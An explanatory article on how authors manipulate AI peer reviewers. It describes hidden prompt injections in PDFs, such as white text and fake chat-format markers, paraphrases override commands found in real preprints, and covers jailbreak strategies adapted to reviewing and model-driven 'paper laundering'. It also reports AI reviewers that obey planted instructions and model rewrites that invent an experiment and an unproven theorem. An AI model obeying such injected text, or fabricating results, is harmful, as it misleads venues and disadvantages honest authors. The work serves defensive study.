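# Threat models for authors who manipulate AI reviewers, and how they differ from jailbreaks

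## AI reviewers, threat models and jailbreaks

In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers to judge a paper before it decides whether to publish. An AI reviewer is a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that assesses a submitted paper and returns a score, comments or a recommendation. Some venues run AI reviewers themselves, while elsewhere human reviewers upload papers to a chatbot through their own accounts. Both practices have grown as submissions have increased faster than the number of people willing to review them. AAAI, a large annual AI conference, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 meeting, up from roughly 15,000 the year before.

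An author who expects a language model to judge his paper has a reason to write for the model. In a jailbreak, the best-known misuse of language models, a user types requests into a chatbot to get something its maker trained it to withhold. The author instead submits a document, which someone else gives to a model whose instructions he usually hasn't seen. The same situation arises in code review, hiring and litigation when a model assesses a document from a party with a stake in the result, but most of the evidence comes from scientific publishing.

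### From the PDF to the decision

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the AI system that reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI-26. An author controlled the words, figures and layout of the submitted PDF, and anything in the file that does not show on the page, but nothing that happened after the upload.

Software then converted the file into input for a model. One program resampled the images to a common resolution, another converted the pages to plain text with simple markup for mathematics and tables, and the later stages received this text together with the PDF. Whoever runs an AI reviewer chooses the extraction software, and services differ. *IntraGuard* (2026), a study of text that conference committees can insert in PDFs against reviewers who outsource their work to chatbots, attributes part of the variation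 in its results to differences in how chatbots parse files. Parsing can make the model's input differ from what a person reads. A parser may lose content that every reader sees, and AAAI-26 participants complained of misread equations and tables. It may also pass on text that no reader sees. Hidden instructions, including those found in public preprints in mid-2025, rely on this.

The reviewing prompt comes next and gives the model its instructions for reviewing the paper. The AAAI-26 organisers wrote separate prompts for five stages, which covered the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. In some stages the model could run code to check the mathematics or search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The company that supplied the model kept control of its parameters and training.

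The committee received the AI review, clearly labeled, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review had no score or recommendation. Senior committee members and area chairs decided which papers went forward, and they could use the AI review or ignore it. An author trying to exploit this system would have had to make its list of weaknesses shorter or milder, then hope that a person took the list into account.

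### Three uses of an AI reviewer

A reviewer's private use of a chatbot is the hardest use for an author to foresee. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) models this reviewer as "honest-but-lazy". He wants to be fair, but he does not plan to read the paper thoroughly and bases his report almost entirely on what a popular free chatbot returns. Conferences have different rules on such use. In 2025 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, forbade reviewers to give submissions to a language model. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, required reviewers for its 2026 meeting to disclose any use of a model and held them responsible for the output (ICLR, 2025). Its current *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires a reviewer who has used a model for any part of a review to file the assessment he wrote himself. If he complies, the committee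 has at least one judgement that text aimed at a model could not have altered.

In 2026, ICML had two rules on AI use by reviewers. Under its *LLM Policy*, the permissive rule lets a reviewer feed the submission into a privacy-compliant model, while the conservative rule allows no model at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers who had submitted them broke rules on AI use that they had explicitly accepted. An author therefore cannot count on a human reader even at a venue that bans AI use.

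The best available figures on how often AI writes peer reviews come from ICLR 2026. Pangram, a company that sells detectors of AI-written text, classified 15,899 of that year's reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 75,800 reviews, so 21% were classified as fully AI-generated. An author's chance of getting at least one such review is higher, because each paper gets several reviews. Of the 19,490 papers under review, 8,015 had at least one human and at least one AI review, so at least 41% of papers received an AI review. These figures depend on Pangram's own classifier, although Baumann and colleagues tested its labels. The classifier also analyzes only the finished text, so it cannot show whether a model formed the opinion or only wrote it up.

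When a conference adds an official AI review to the human ones, as AAAI-26 did, the author has a more predictable target. He knows that a model will read his paper, and the same system reviews every competitor's paper. Price is no longer much of an obstacle, since the AAAI-26 AI reviews cost less than a dollar per paper.

When the verdict is fully automated, no human judges the model's output before it decides the outcome. This remains rare. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, point to the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025, which set out to make AI systems both the main authors and the referees. But pressure to automate is growing. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, claim that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. In a small human check,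 three former journal editors compared ten pairs of reviews and favoured the AI review 87% of the time. The manuscripts also came from a service that comments on drafts before submission, so an author had no verdict to gain by deceiving the reviewer.

Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports the pair's view that some journals could drop routine human reviews. The author would submit his paper with an AI review generated from the journal's official prompt, along with his reply to that review. The editor might commission another AI review using private prompts, and would still make the decision. This plan would change what the author knows, because he could test his paper against the official prompt as often as he liked but would have to guess at the private ones.

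The table sets out who controls each step.

| Step | Private use | Official review beside human ones | Fully automated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Author | Author | Author |
| Text extraction | Chatbot's provider | Venue | Venue |
| Reviewing prompt | Human reviewer | Venue | Venue |
| Model | Chatbot's provider | Provider, chosen by the venue | Provider, chosen by the venue |
| Review | Human reviewer, who may edit it | Venue | Venue |
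| Decision | Editors or chairs | Editors or chairs | AI reviewer, under the venue's rules |

### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a description of an attacker's goal, knowledge, capability (what he can change) and constraints (what limits him). Security researchers write these down because a claim of safety means little without them. For example, a filter that stops an attacker who has one attempt may fail if he has a thousand.

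An attacker's capabilities largely determine the type of attack. In the classification that Wang, Liu and colleagues use for attacks on machine-learning systems, an attacker who can corrupt the training data mounts a poisoning attack, while one who can alter only the input to a finished model mounts an evasion attack. Their example of evasion is a handwritten digit with subtle changes, which a person still sees as a 3 but the model confidently labels an 8. An author attacking an AI reviewer controls only the submitted document, so he is limited to evasion. His knowledge of the model can vary more. With white-box access, he can inspect the model's parameters and compute which changes will alter its output. With black-box access, he can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

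A jailbreak is an input, normally written by the model's user, that gets a model to produce content its maker trained it to refuse, such as working malware. The user writes his side of the conversation and can rewrite it as often as he likes. He usually has only black-box access, but he sees every answer, so he can tell at once whether an attempt has worked. He can also borrow methods that other people share online. He is constrained by the model's trained refusals, the provider's filters and the risk of losing his account. He doesn't have to deceive anyone else, because only he reads the output.

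### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Writers do not always distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection. A jailbreak tries to get past refusals that the model's maker trained into it. In a direct prompt injection, a user's message overrides the standing instructions that an application's developer gave the model, for instance to make the application do a different job or reveal those instructions. A single message can do both.

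*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is the user who asks for a summary of it. The paper demonstrated such attacks on code-completion tools and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever page its user had open, and it followed instructions on the page that the user could not see.

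Two of the delivery routes they list are similar to routes in peer review. In one, the attacker emails a system that processes mail automatically, such as a spam filter. A paper submitted to a venue's own AI reviewer reaches the model in much the same way. In the other, the attacker tricks a user into pasting the attacker's text into a chatbot. Something similar happens when a reviewer privately uses a chatbot, except that the author needs no trick because the reviewer uploads the PDF voluntarily.

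The weakness arises because a language model receives its standing instructions, the reviewing prompt and the extracted paper as one sequence of text, which it then continues. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give some parts priority, but nothing in the models' design prevents them from following an instruction written in the paper. A database can receive commands and data separately, so a customer's name that looks like a command is still treated as a name. Language models have no equivalent separation, which is why Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted text to running untrusted code. Collu and colleagues trace the problem to the transformer, the architecture underlying these models, and add that attackers have quickly found new wordings to defeat each new defence.

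An AI reviewer is also harder to protect from manipulation than a summariser, which could in principle report everything in a document without being influenced by it. A reviewer's verdict has to depend on the paper's arguments and evidence. Even if the model separated instructions from data perfectly, an author could still influence the verdict through what the paper claims and how it is written.

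### Notation for a manipulated review

Let x be the original document and x′ the version that the author has edited with the AI reviewer in mind. Let f be the AI reviewer's score, V the merit that careful experts would find in the document, and τ the score at which the venue accepts. Suppose that τ = 6 and that the experts and the AI reviewer would both give the original a 5, so V(x) = f(x) = 5. The author then rewrites the introduction in a more confident tone without changing any experiments. Experts would still give the paper V(x′) = 5, but the AI reviewer returns f(x′) = 6.5. Because f(x) < τ ≤ f(x′), the recommendation changes from reject to accept, which is called a decision flip. If the author had instead run a missing control experiment that raised both V and f to 6.5, the same flip would have meant that peer review was working as intended.

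Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, define manipulation in nearly these terms, as a shift in the outcome without a commensurate improvement in the scientific evidence. They also warn that a higher score with the science held fixed shows only that the evaluator is sensitive to something, which could be clearer writing. Nobody observes V directly, so an experimenter who leaves the methods, data and results alone assumes that V has not changed. But clearer text may let experts see merit they had missed, and some experts count clarity as a merit in itself.

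A high score from an AI reviewer does not show that an author manipulated it. When Baumann and colleagues had AI reviewers score a random sample of ICLR 2026 papers, a GPT model gave an average of 7.3 and a Claude model 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. Papers that nobody had manipulated also received high scores. Studies should therefore measure f(x′) − f(x), the change in score between the original and manipulated versions of the same paper. For a system that gives no score, such as the one at AAAI-26, a study has to choose another outcome.

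This leaves open how the author changes x into x′, and why. He may plant an instruction that only software reads, or reword the paper in ways that venues allow. He may also conceal a flaw or invent a result, in which case V(x′) can fall while f(x′) rises. His goal may not be a better score. In two of the three threat models that Collu and colleagues set out, the author hides text in his paper to stop or expose a reviewer who has delegated the review to a chatbot. Software that finds hidden text would catch planted instructions but miss rewording, and a ban on hidden text would punish an author who only wanted a human reader. The four views examined next disagree about what kind of attacker the author is, a question that comes before any choice of defence.

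## The view that it is prompt injection with a new goal

One view holds that an author who hides an instruction in his paper is using the indirect prompt injection that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, and that only his aim, a favourable review, is different. If so, venues can take most of their threat model and most of their defences from existing work on prompt injection.

The history of the tactic supports this view. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) traces it to March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan demonstrated that hidden text on personal web pages could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information. Job applicants soon began putting white text in their résumés to deceive automated screening. The résumé is the closer precedent because the applicant, like the author of a paper, wants a better verdict on his own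 document, so even the goal was not entirely new when the tactic reached peer review.

Hidden instructions are also the easiest kind of manipulation to define. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an author who adds something to a paper x to produce x′, under three constraints. The file must still parse as a normal PDF, a human reader must not notice the addition, and the AI reviewer must still return a valid review. Because of the second constraint, experts read the same words in x and x′, so V(x′) = V(x), and nobody can defend a higher score by pointing to clearer writing, as they might with other kinds of edit.

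### The discovery of July 2025

The practice became public when Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden prompts in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China. The Japan Times reported 17 such papers, most of them in computer science. The authors hid the prompts in white text or extremely small fonts and posted the papers on arXiv, a public site where research often appears before it has passed peer review. Lin then searched for telltale phrases and found 18 such papers.

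He sorted them by the instructions in their hidden text. Ten papers contained instructions to disregard earlier instructions and write a positive review. Three contained instructions to recommend acceptance, with reasons to give, and two combined both requests. The other three contained a much longer outline of the review, with strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. The outlines supplied content for the review, whereas the short commands mostly specified how favorable it should be, and this difference mattered when researchers tested the texts.

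Many of the papers used identical wording, which Lin takes as a sign that authors copied from one another. The outline matches, almost word for word, a text that *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had printed seven months earlier to illustrate the attack. At least some authors seem to have taken their method from research that warned against it.

Nobody knows how common the practice was. Lin ran the same searches on four other preprint sites and found no cases, nor did he find any in published, peer-reviewed papers. But a keyword search finds only the wording the searcher expects. An author can also plant the text in the version he submits and delete it before he posts the paper publicly, so Lin treats his count of 18 as a lower bound. One author planned to withdraw his paper after the report, while another defended the hidden text as a counter to lazy reviewers who use AI.

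### What the long outline did to a review

Ye and colleagues had already tested their outline on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. They had it review papers submitted to ICLR 2024, with and without the outline in tiny white type after each paper's conclusion. About 3% of the outline's points appeared in reviews of the original papers, compared with 92% when the outline was added. The share of the model's points that human reviewers had also made fell from 53% to 16%.

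These figures measure control over the content of a review, which matters at a venue such as AAAI-26, where the AI review had no score. To estimate the effect on ratings, Ye and colleagues trained a second model to predict a rating from a review's text. The average predicted rating rose from 5.34 to 7.99 out of 10. Ratings also rose in two other published review systems, from 3.40 to 6.27 in one and from 5.82 to 7.26 in the other.

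They also simulated the effect on a whole conference. When manipulated AI reviews replaced 5% of the human ones, 12% of the papers in the top 30% dropped out of it. Since conferences accept a limited share of submissions, some authors who had done nothing wrong would have their papers rejected.

### The Exploit threat model

Collu and colleagues call their formal description of this attacker Exploit. The author wants the model to write a review that supports acceptance, whether by overlooking glaring weaknesses, praising the paper too much, or simply recommending acceptance. He doesn't know which model or prompt the reviewer will use, but he can guess at both. The reviewer will surely ask the model for a review, and a reviewer in a hurry will probably choose a free, popular chatbot that accepts PDFs.

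This threat model depends largely on the "honest-but-lazy" reviewer, who adopts whatever verdict the chatbot returns. Collu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack would have no effect if the reviewer read the paper and formed his own opinion. Their description also covers a venue that runs its own AI reviewer, where an individual's laziness matters less.

Collu and colleagues did not know what prompt a reviewer would use, so they asked researchers at four European universities what they would type if they wanted a chatbot to write their review. Four people answered, with prompts ranging from 130 to more than 1,000 words. Collu and colleagues then took 26 papers that ICLR had rejected, hid an instruction on the first page of each, and uploaded them by hand to ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o. They repeated every combination of paper and prompt ten times.

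The original papers received an average score of 7.93 out of 10. Hidden text phrased as the user's own preference raised the average to 9.79, and hidden text that gave the model a role to play raised it to 9.01. Under the four reviewing prompts, the averages for the more effective text ranged only from 9.66 to 9.92. Not knowing the prompt barely weakened the attack here, although four volunteers, all writing for the same conference, can't represent every reviewer.

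Not knowing the model hurt the attacker more. On two of the papers, OpenAI's o3 model raised its average score from 6.40 to 9.39 with one hidden text and 8.22 with the other. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 7.23 to only 7.78 and 8.19, and Collu and colleagues had to adjust the hidden text to get even that increase. They changed its formatting markers, which resemble those that chat software uses to separate a user's request from other material. When they removed the markers from a different hidden instruction, meant to leave a trace in the review, its success rate on the two papers fell from at least 90% to 5% or less.

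The markers make part of the paper look like part of the reviewing prompt, and someone attacking an email assistant could use the same trick for the same reason. This is good evidence for the view that the attack exploits a known weakness. Collu and colleagues say that they are not proposing "a new attack", because security researchers already know prompt injection well.

ICLR had rejected all 26 papers, but GPT-4o gave the originals nearly 8 out of 10, and an 8 means accept on ICLR's scale. In the notation of the previous section, f(x) was already above τ for a typical paper in the sample. The hidden text could therefore raise a paper's score and perhaps its rank, but it could turn few GPT-4o rejections into acceptances.

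*Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted reviewing, reports the same pattern in another set of rejected ICLR papers taken from arXiv. The papers scored above the borderline before anyone added hidden text. It offers two explanations. The first is that authors revise after a rejection, so the public version is better than the one reviewers saw. This can't explain much of Collu and colleagues' result, because they chose papers whose public version matched the submission. The second is that authors post only the rejected papers they still believe in, which could apply to both samples. A much larger test supports a third possibility, that the models are too generous.

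### Why the crude prompts failed in one test and worked in another

Before writing their own attacks, Collu and colleagues tried one of the short commands from the arXiv preprints. They placed it in white text at the end of two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each version. One paper's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7, and the other's stayed at 8. The reviews still listed weaknesses, although the command had forbidden it. GPT-4o had received the hidden text, since it confirmed when asked that the text was there.

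In a larger test on the same two papers, with all four reviewing prompts, five hidden texts from the preprints had no measurable effect. The long outline from Ye and colleagues raised scores, but by less than Collu and colleagues' own texts. Collu and colleagues conclude that the prompts discovered in real papers "did not meaningfully affect the peer-review process". This holds for the short commands, but it is too strong for all 18 papers in Lin's list, because three of them carried nearly the same outline that raised GPT-4o's scores.

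Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, seems to have reached the opposite conclusion about simple prompts. He had ten models review 1,000 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2024, and added two sentences that praised the paper and asked for high scores. He also tried a version that condemned the paper and asked for low scores. He counted a paper as accepted if the model rated it borderline accept or higher, a level that 43% of the human ratings reached.

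| Model | Accepted, original | Accepted, with praise added | Accepted, with condemnation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
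| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Most of these models accepted nearly every paper even without the attack, so reaching a 100% acceptance rate was often only a small increase. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 94% of the original papers, even though the reviewing prompt told it that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter. By Keuper's measure, the two papers in the GPT-4o test would probably have counted as accepted both before and after the attack. Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from their baselines and from what they counted. Keuper remarks that authors hardly need to cheat when the models accept so many papers.

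The condemning version is more informative because acceptance rates had room to fall. It cut the rate to zero in five models, including two that had accepted 94% of the originals and one that had accepted 99%. No author would plant such a text in their own paper, but the result shows that a couple of sentences could outweigh everything else in the document.

Baselines can't explain GPT-5-mini's rise from 54% to 100%. The set-up probably mattered here. Keuper put the added sentences at the start of the message containing the paper, while the short command in the GPT-4o test came at the end. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, found that instructions near the beginning of a document consistently had more influence. The wording also differed. The short commands from the preprints ordered the model to abandon its instructions, and Collu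 and colleagues suspect that they failed partly because they conflicted with the reviewer's request. Praise and a request for high scores are compatible with writing a review.

The studies also used different models; Keuper's ten did not include GPT-4o. Because the studies differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. The safest reading is that a crude hidden instruction may do nothing or may decide the verdict, and an author who can't test it can't know which.

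An author who hides instructions in a paper can't be sure that the model will receive them. Keuper added his sentences after the papers had gone through text extraction, so his main experiment assumes that hidden text survives this step. When he checked this separately, white and tiny text reached ChatGPT and survived software that reads the text stored in a PDF. It disappeared when the software worked from an image of the page, and it did not reach the web version of Gemini. But Collu and colleagues got Gemini to confirm a word from their hidden text. Perhaps Google's service handled files differently at different times, or the two ways of hiding text were not equivalent.

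In a small test by Lin, hidden prompts did not change Gemini's output when he explicitly asked it for critical comments. A demanding reviewing prompt may override a hidden request for praise, or Gemini may never have received the request.

Three open models in the table (models that anyone can download and run) barely reacted to either text. They also gave scores that are not on ICLR's scale in more than half of their reviews. Keuper speculates that they missed the attack because they follow instructions badly, and that models which follow instructions precisely may be more vulnerable. If so, progress in AI would make the problem worse, though the next set of experiments gives some reason to doubt that.

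### Jailbreak techniques adapted for reviewing

Sahoo and colleagues tested the link with earlier attacks more directly by rewriting 15 strategies from jailbreak research to seek high scores instead of forbidden content. Some disguise the instruction, some present the reviewing task as a different, harmless task, and others use invented evidence or endorsements. The study assumes an author who has no access to the model's parameters or the exact reviewing prompt but understands how AI reviewing generally works.

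Sahoo and colleagues hid each text at the end of the last page and converted the PDFs with software that keeps hidden text. Thirteen models then scored the papers on seven criteria, for a maximum of 35 points, and a total above 20 counted as some form of acceptance. The eight open models reviewed 200 documents, while the five commercial ones reviewed 50 to limit the cost. Some documents (30 of the 200 and 15 of the 50) were blank conference templates, included to test whether an attack could win acceptance for a paper with no scientific content.

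Several open models did very badly. Sahoo and colleagues report decision flip rates of up to 86.26%, the highest being for Mistral Small under one of the disguise strategies. This figure is the rise in the model's acceptance rate, a net change over all the documents, including templates, and not the share of rejected papers that an attacker could expect to get accepted. The acceptance rate of Gemma 3, Google's open model, rose by 81.64 points under another strategy. Size did not explain the differences, because Qwen3, which is slightly larger than Gemma 3, hardly reacted to most of the strategies.

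The acceptance rate of Tulu 3, a small open model, rose by the same 35.35 points under 11 of the 15 strategies. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that the model fell back on a fixed verdict without processing the attacks. In such a case, almost any extra text might work, so a higher acceptance rate is weak evidence about the particular strategy.

The commercial models were much harder to manipulate. GPT-5's acceptance rate did not rise under any of the strategies, and Claude Haiku 4.5's never rose by more than two percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, with a rise of up to 13 points. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that its skill with complex instructions made it more likely to work through an attack disguised as a puzzle. Keuper speculated something similar, but GPT-5 also follows complex instructions well, and its verdicts did not change.

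Results for GPT-5-mini complicate any claim that newer models are safe, because the same model can look defenceless in one pipeline and robust in another. Keuper raised its acceptance rate from 54% to 100% with two plain sentences, whereas 15 more elaborate strategies left its rate unchanged in this study. The two studies placed their attacks at opposite ends of the input and used different reviewing prompts and acceptance thresholds.

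Appeals to authority and consensus gave the least predictable results. A claim that other researchers had unanimously approved the work lowered the average score from Falcon 3, an open model, by about four points out of 35, and GPT-5's by about one. An endorsement from a supposed expert also lowered Gemma 3's scores by about four points, but it raised Mistral Small's acceptance rate by almost 55 percentage points. An author who picks the wrong strategy for the model reviewing his paper can therefore hurt his own paper's chances. A jailbreaker would see the failure at once and try something else, but the author may get only one attempt and never learn what went wrong.

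On the whole, these experiments support a qualified version of the view. Jailbreak techniques can work against AI reviewers, sometimes with dramatic results, but success against one model is weak evidence of success against another. Sahoo and colleagues also propose a weighted measure of vulnerability that treats turning a rejection into an acceptance as worse than slightly inflating a score.

### The objection that hidden instructions are banned and patchable

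Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that hidden instructions deserve much attention. Venues can forbid them without forbidding anything that honest authors do. ICLR did so for its 2026 conference, and it classes them as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). Hidden text also leaves evidence in the file. Lin recommends that journals compare the text software extracts from a PDF with the text it recognises in an image of the same pages. A large difference suggests hidden text. A venue could run this check once, when the paper arrives, and protect both its own AI reviewer and every reviewer who later uploads the file to a chatbot.

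Better models also resist these attacks. If 15 attack strategies failed against GPT-5 in 2025, the problem might disappear as reviewers move to newer systems.

Those who hold the view can reply that people have made similar predictions about prompt injection before, and that each patch has closed only one route. In the most recent large test, Li and colleagues hid a simple command in 898 NeurIPS and ICLR papers and gave the papers to 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The command looked like an ordinary line of text to a human reader, but extraction software produced different text from it. To avoid the problem of high baselines, they counted only papers that a model had originally scored below 8. The command still raised a substantial fraction of these to 8 or above, though the fraction differed sharply between model families. So in May 2026, a command as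 crude as those on arXiv could still work on some recent systems.

The patches have drawbacks. Working from images of the pages removes hidden text, but Collu and colleagues point out that text recognition makes errors, and that a model given only the recognised text misses figures and other important content. Equations and tables can cause innocent mismatches in the comparison that Lin recommends, so a venue would need people to check the alarms. Searching for known phrases takes less effort but is easier to defeat. When Collu and colleagues disguised one of their hidden texts against such searches, it still worked in 79% of trials, down from 93%.

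The Dutch news agency HOP found the same weakness in an informal test. According to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, ChatGPT at first recognised a preprint as one of the papers caught with hidden prompts and called the text a serious breach of integrity. After HOP slightly reworded the hidden text, ChatGPT recommended a strong accept. The evidence is anecdotal, since HOP tested one paper and chatbots' answers vary between attempts, but it suggests that the first response depended on the publicity around a known text rather than on a general ability to spot hidden instructions.

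The incentive to manipulate AI reviewers may grow as they improve in other ways. Authors have little reason to manipulate a reviewer that accepts 99% of papers. By contrast, GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower than human reviewers did in Li and colleagues' test. A stricter AI reviewer is more useful to a venue, but it also rejects more papers, which might tempt more authors to cheat.

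The reply is more convincing on whether the threat persists, since tests from 2026 still find it. But that doesn't mean most authors would choose hidden text. Ye and colleagues expected cautious authors to avoid it because a ban could hurt their careers. They also studied a tactic such authors could use openly, which is to disclose minor limitations that they could easily fix later. Criticisms in AI reviews matched the disclosed limitations 4.5 times as closely as criticisms in human reviews did. Scans for hidden text would not catch this tactic, and conferences such as NeurIPS encourage authors to disclose limitations.

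## The view that permitted rewording is the main threat

Some researchers think venues should worry most about authors who edit only text that everyone can see, in ways that venues allow, and keep whatever changes bring a better verdict from an AI reviewer. For example, such an author might volunteer a few minor limitations to draw attention away from larger ones.

An author can reword a paper to suit an AI reviewer without breaking the rules. The ICML 2026 call for papers, which Baumann and colleagues quote, lets authors use language models to help with their writing but forbids prompt injection, under penalty of rejection without review. A ban on rewording for AI reviewers would be hard to write and even harder to enforce, since authors have always revised their papers to please reviewers.

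### From hidden text to visible changes

In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that small visible changes to a paper could raise its score. (This is a different Lin from the one who catalogued hidden prompts in preprints.) They used four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to score papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023. For each paper, they obtained a review and looked for passages whose wording reappeared in it, assuming that the model had attended to these most. They then altered those passages and kept the version that scored highest. Some alterations added typos or stray punctuation, while others replaced words with near-synonyms or rewrote sentences in another style.

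The attacks succeeded on between 71% and 92% of papers, depending on the model and the type of change. But Lin and colleagues counted an attack as a success if it raised the sum of eight scores, for qualities such as originality and soundness, by at least one point. The average rise in that sum was between 2.4 and 4.7 points, or about 0.3 to 0.6 points per quality. The search also made dozens of queries per paper and kept the best result, so some of the high scores it kept will be due to chance.

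Changing the style of sentences moved GPT-4o-mini's scores for substance and for comparison with earlier work more easily than its score for clarity. This pattern is hard to explain as a reward for better prose.

Typing errors are a poor test of the view that permitted rewording is the main threat. No venue bans them, but no author adds them to help readers, and a human reviewer may judge the paper more harshly for them. A more convincing test would use edits that an honest author might make anyway.

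### Paper laundering

Baumann and colleagues use the term "paper laundering" for a cosmetic rewrite that raises a paper's AI review score without improving the science. They gave a language model a paper's full source and an AI review of it, and asked for a version that would score higher. The model had to keep all the figures and tables. It made one attempt, which cost about 25 cents, and the AI reviewer then scored the new version.

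They ran this on 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers, using every combination of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across the 24 combinations, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly all of them. GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more than GPT-5.1's did with every reviewer. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores for the rewrites more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own text.

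A gain of 0.45 points would probably change few decisions in this sample, because GPT-5.1's average score for the original papers was already above 6, and a 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold. The result matters mainly because the rewrite took little effort.

Baumann and colleagues say that laundering differs from an adversarial attack because the author doesn't search for wording that works, target particular passages or hide instructions. He can even do it openly, by acknowledging that he used AI to improve his writing. This describes the method well but not the intent, since all four prompts asked for a version that would earn a perfect score, and one also told the model to use framing and emphasis to bias an AI reviewer.

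The rewrites didn't always stay within the rules either. When the researchers read five of the papers that had gained at least a point, they found mostly stylistic changes, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But the rewrites had also added an invented experiment to one paper and a new theorem without a proof to another. Conferences hold authors responsible for everything in their papers, so an author who submitted such a rewrite without reading it could be guilty of misconduct. The average gain of 0.45 points therefore reflects both permitted rewording and changes that no venue allows.

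### Rewording with the evidence held fixed

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tried to separate the two by stating in advance which parts of a paper the author may change. They divide its source into three zones:

- The free zone contains the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. The author may rewrite these but may not add scientific claims that the original paper doesn't support.
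- The limited zone contains the descriptions of methods and the analysis of results. He may rephrase or reorganise these but must preserve the facts.
- The fixed zone contains the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results, which he may not change.

The author's problem is then to find the best permitted revision. Let C(x) be the set of all revisions of a paper x that respect the zones, and R(x) the reviews that an AI reviewer writes of x. He wants the x′ that achieves

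max J(R(x), R(x′)), over all x′ in C(x),

where J measures how much more favourable the new reviews are than the old ones. If J counted only scores, this would amount to maximising f(x′) − f(x). But J also counts the comments, so the threat model covers reviews without scores, such as those at AAAI-26. The requirement that x′ belong to C(x) takes the place of the assumption that merit hasn't changed, V(x′) = V(x). It is a rule about where the author may edit, though, and not a measurement of merit.

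Nobody can compute this maximum, because the author can't see inside the AI reviewer and the possible rewordings are practically endless. Yang and colleagues automated trial and error instead, a method they call adversarial repackaging. A model picks out the recurring complaints in three AI reviews of the original paper, chooses from a list of 21 kinds of edit, and revises the paper. The AI reviewer then writes three reviews of the new version, and a judge model compares them with the original three. The program keeps the revision only if the new reviews contain clearly more praise and not much harsher criticism, and if a combined measure of scores and comments beats the best version so far. Otherwise, it returns to that best version and tries a different revision. The process runs for up to eight rounds.

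### Results on three AI reviewers

Yang and colleagues collected more than 500 recent preprints on machine learning, computer vision and language processing. They chose unpublished papers to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. They left out papers that AI reviewers rated very low or well above the acceptance threshold, so the results apply to middling papers. In the main experiment, the model that reviewed a paper also revised it.

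| AI reviewer | Original average | Average after revision | Mean gain | Papers gaining at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |

Across the three reviewers, the mean gain was 1.21 points and the attack success rate was 75.1%, where success means a gain of at least one point. A successful attack doesn't necessarily change the decision. The reviewing prompt used an ICLR scale with ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, where a 5 is marginally below acceptance, so a paper that received three 3s would count as a success if two of them became 5s. Some papers did cross the acceptance threshold, but the averages from both Claude models stayed below 6.

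They also had the same models score 64 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025 whose acceptance decisions were known, which helps show how much a point is worth. Sonnet 4.5 gave the accepted papers an average of 6.31 and the rejected ones 5.37, a difference of 0.94. Rewording raised the preprints' average by more than that, but only to 5.42, about the average for the rejected ICLR papers. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and the models may have seen the ICLR papers in training. It suggests that rewording could greatly improve a weak paper's rank without raising its score to the level of a typical accepted paper.

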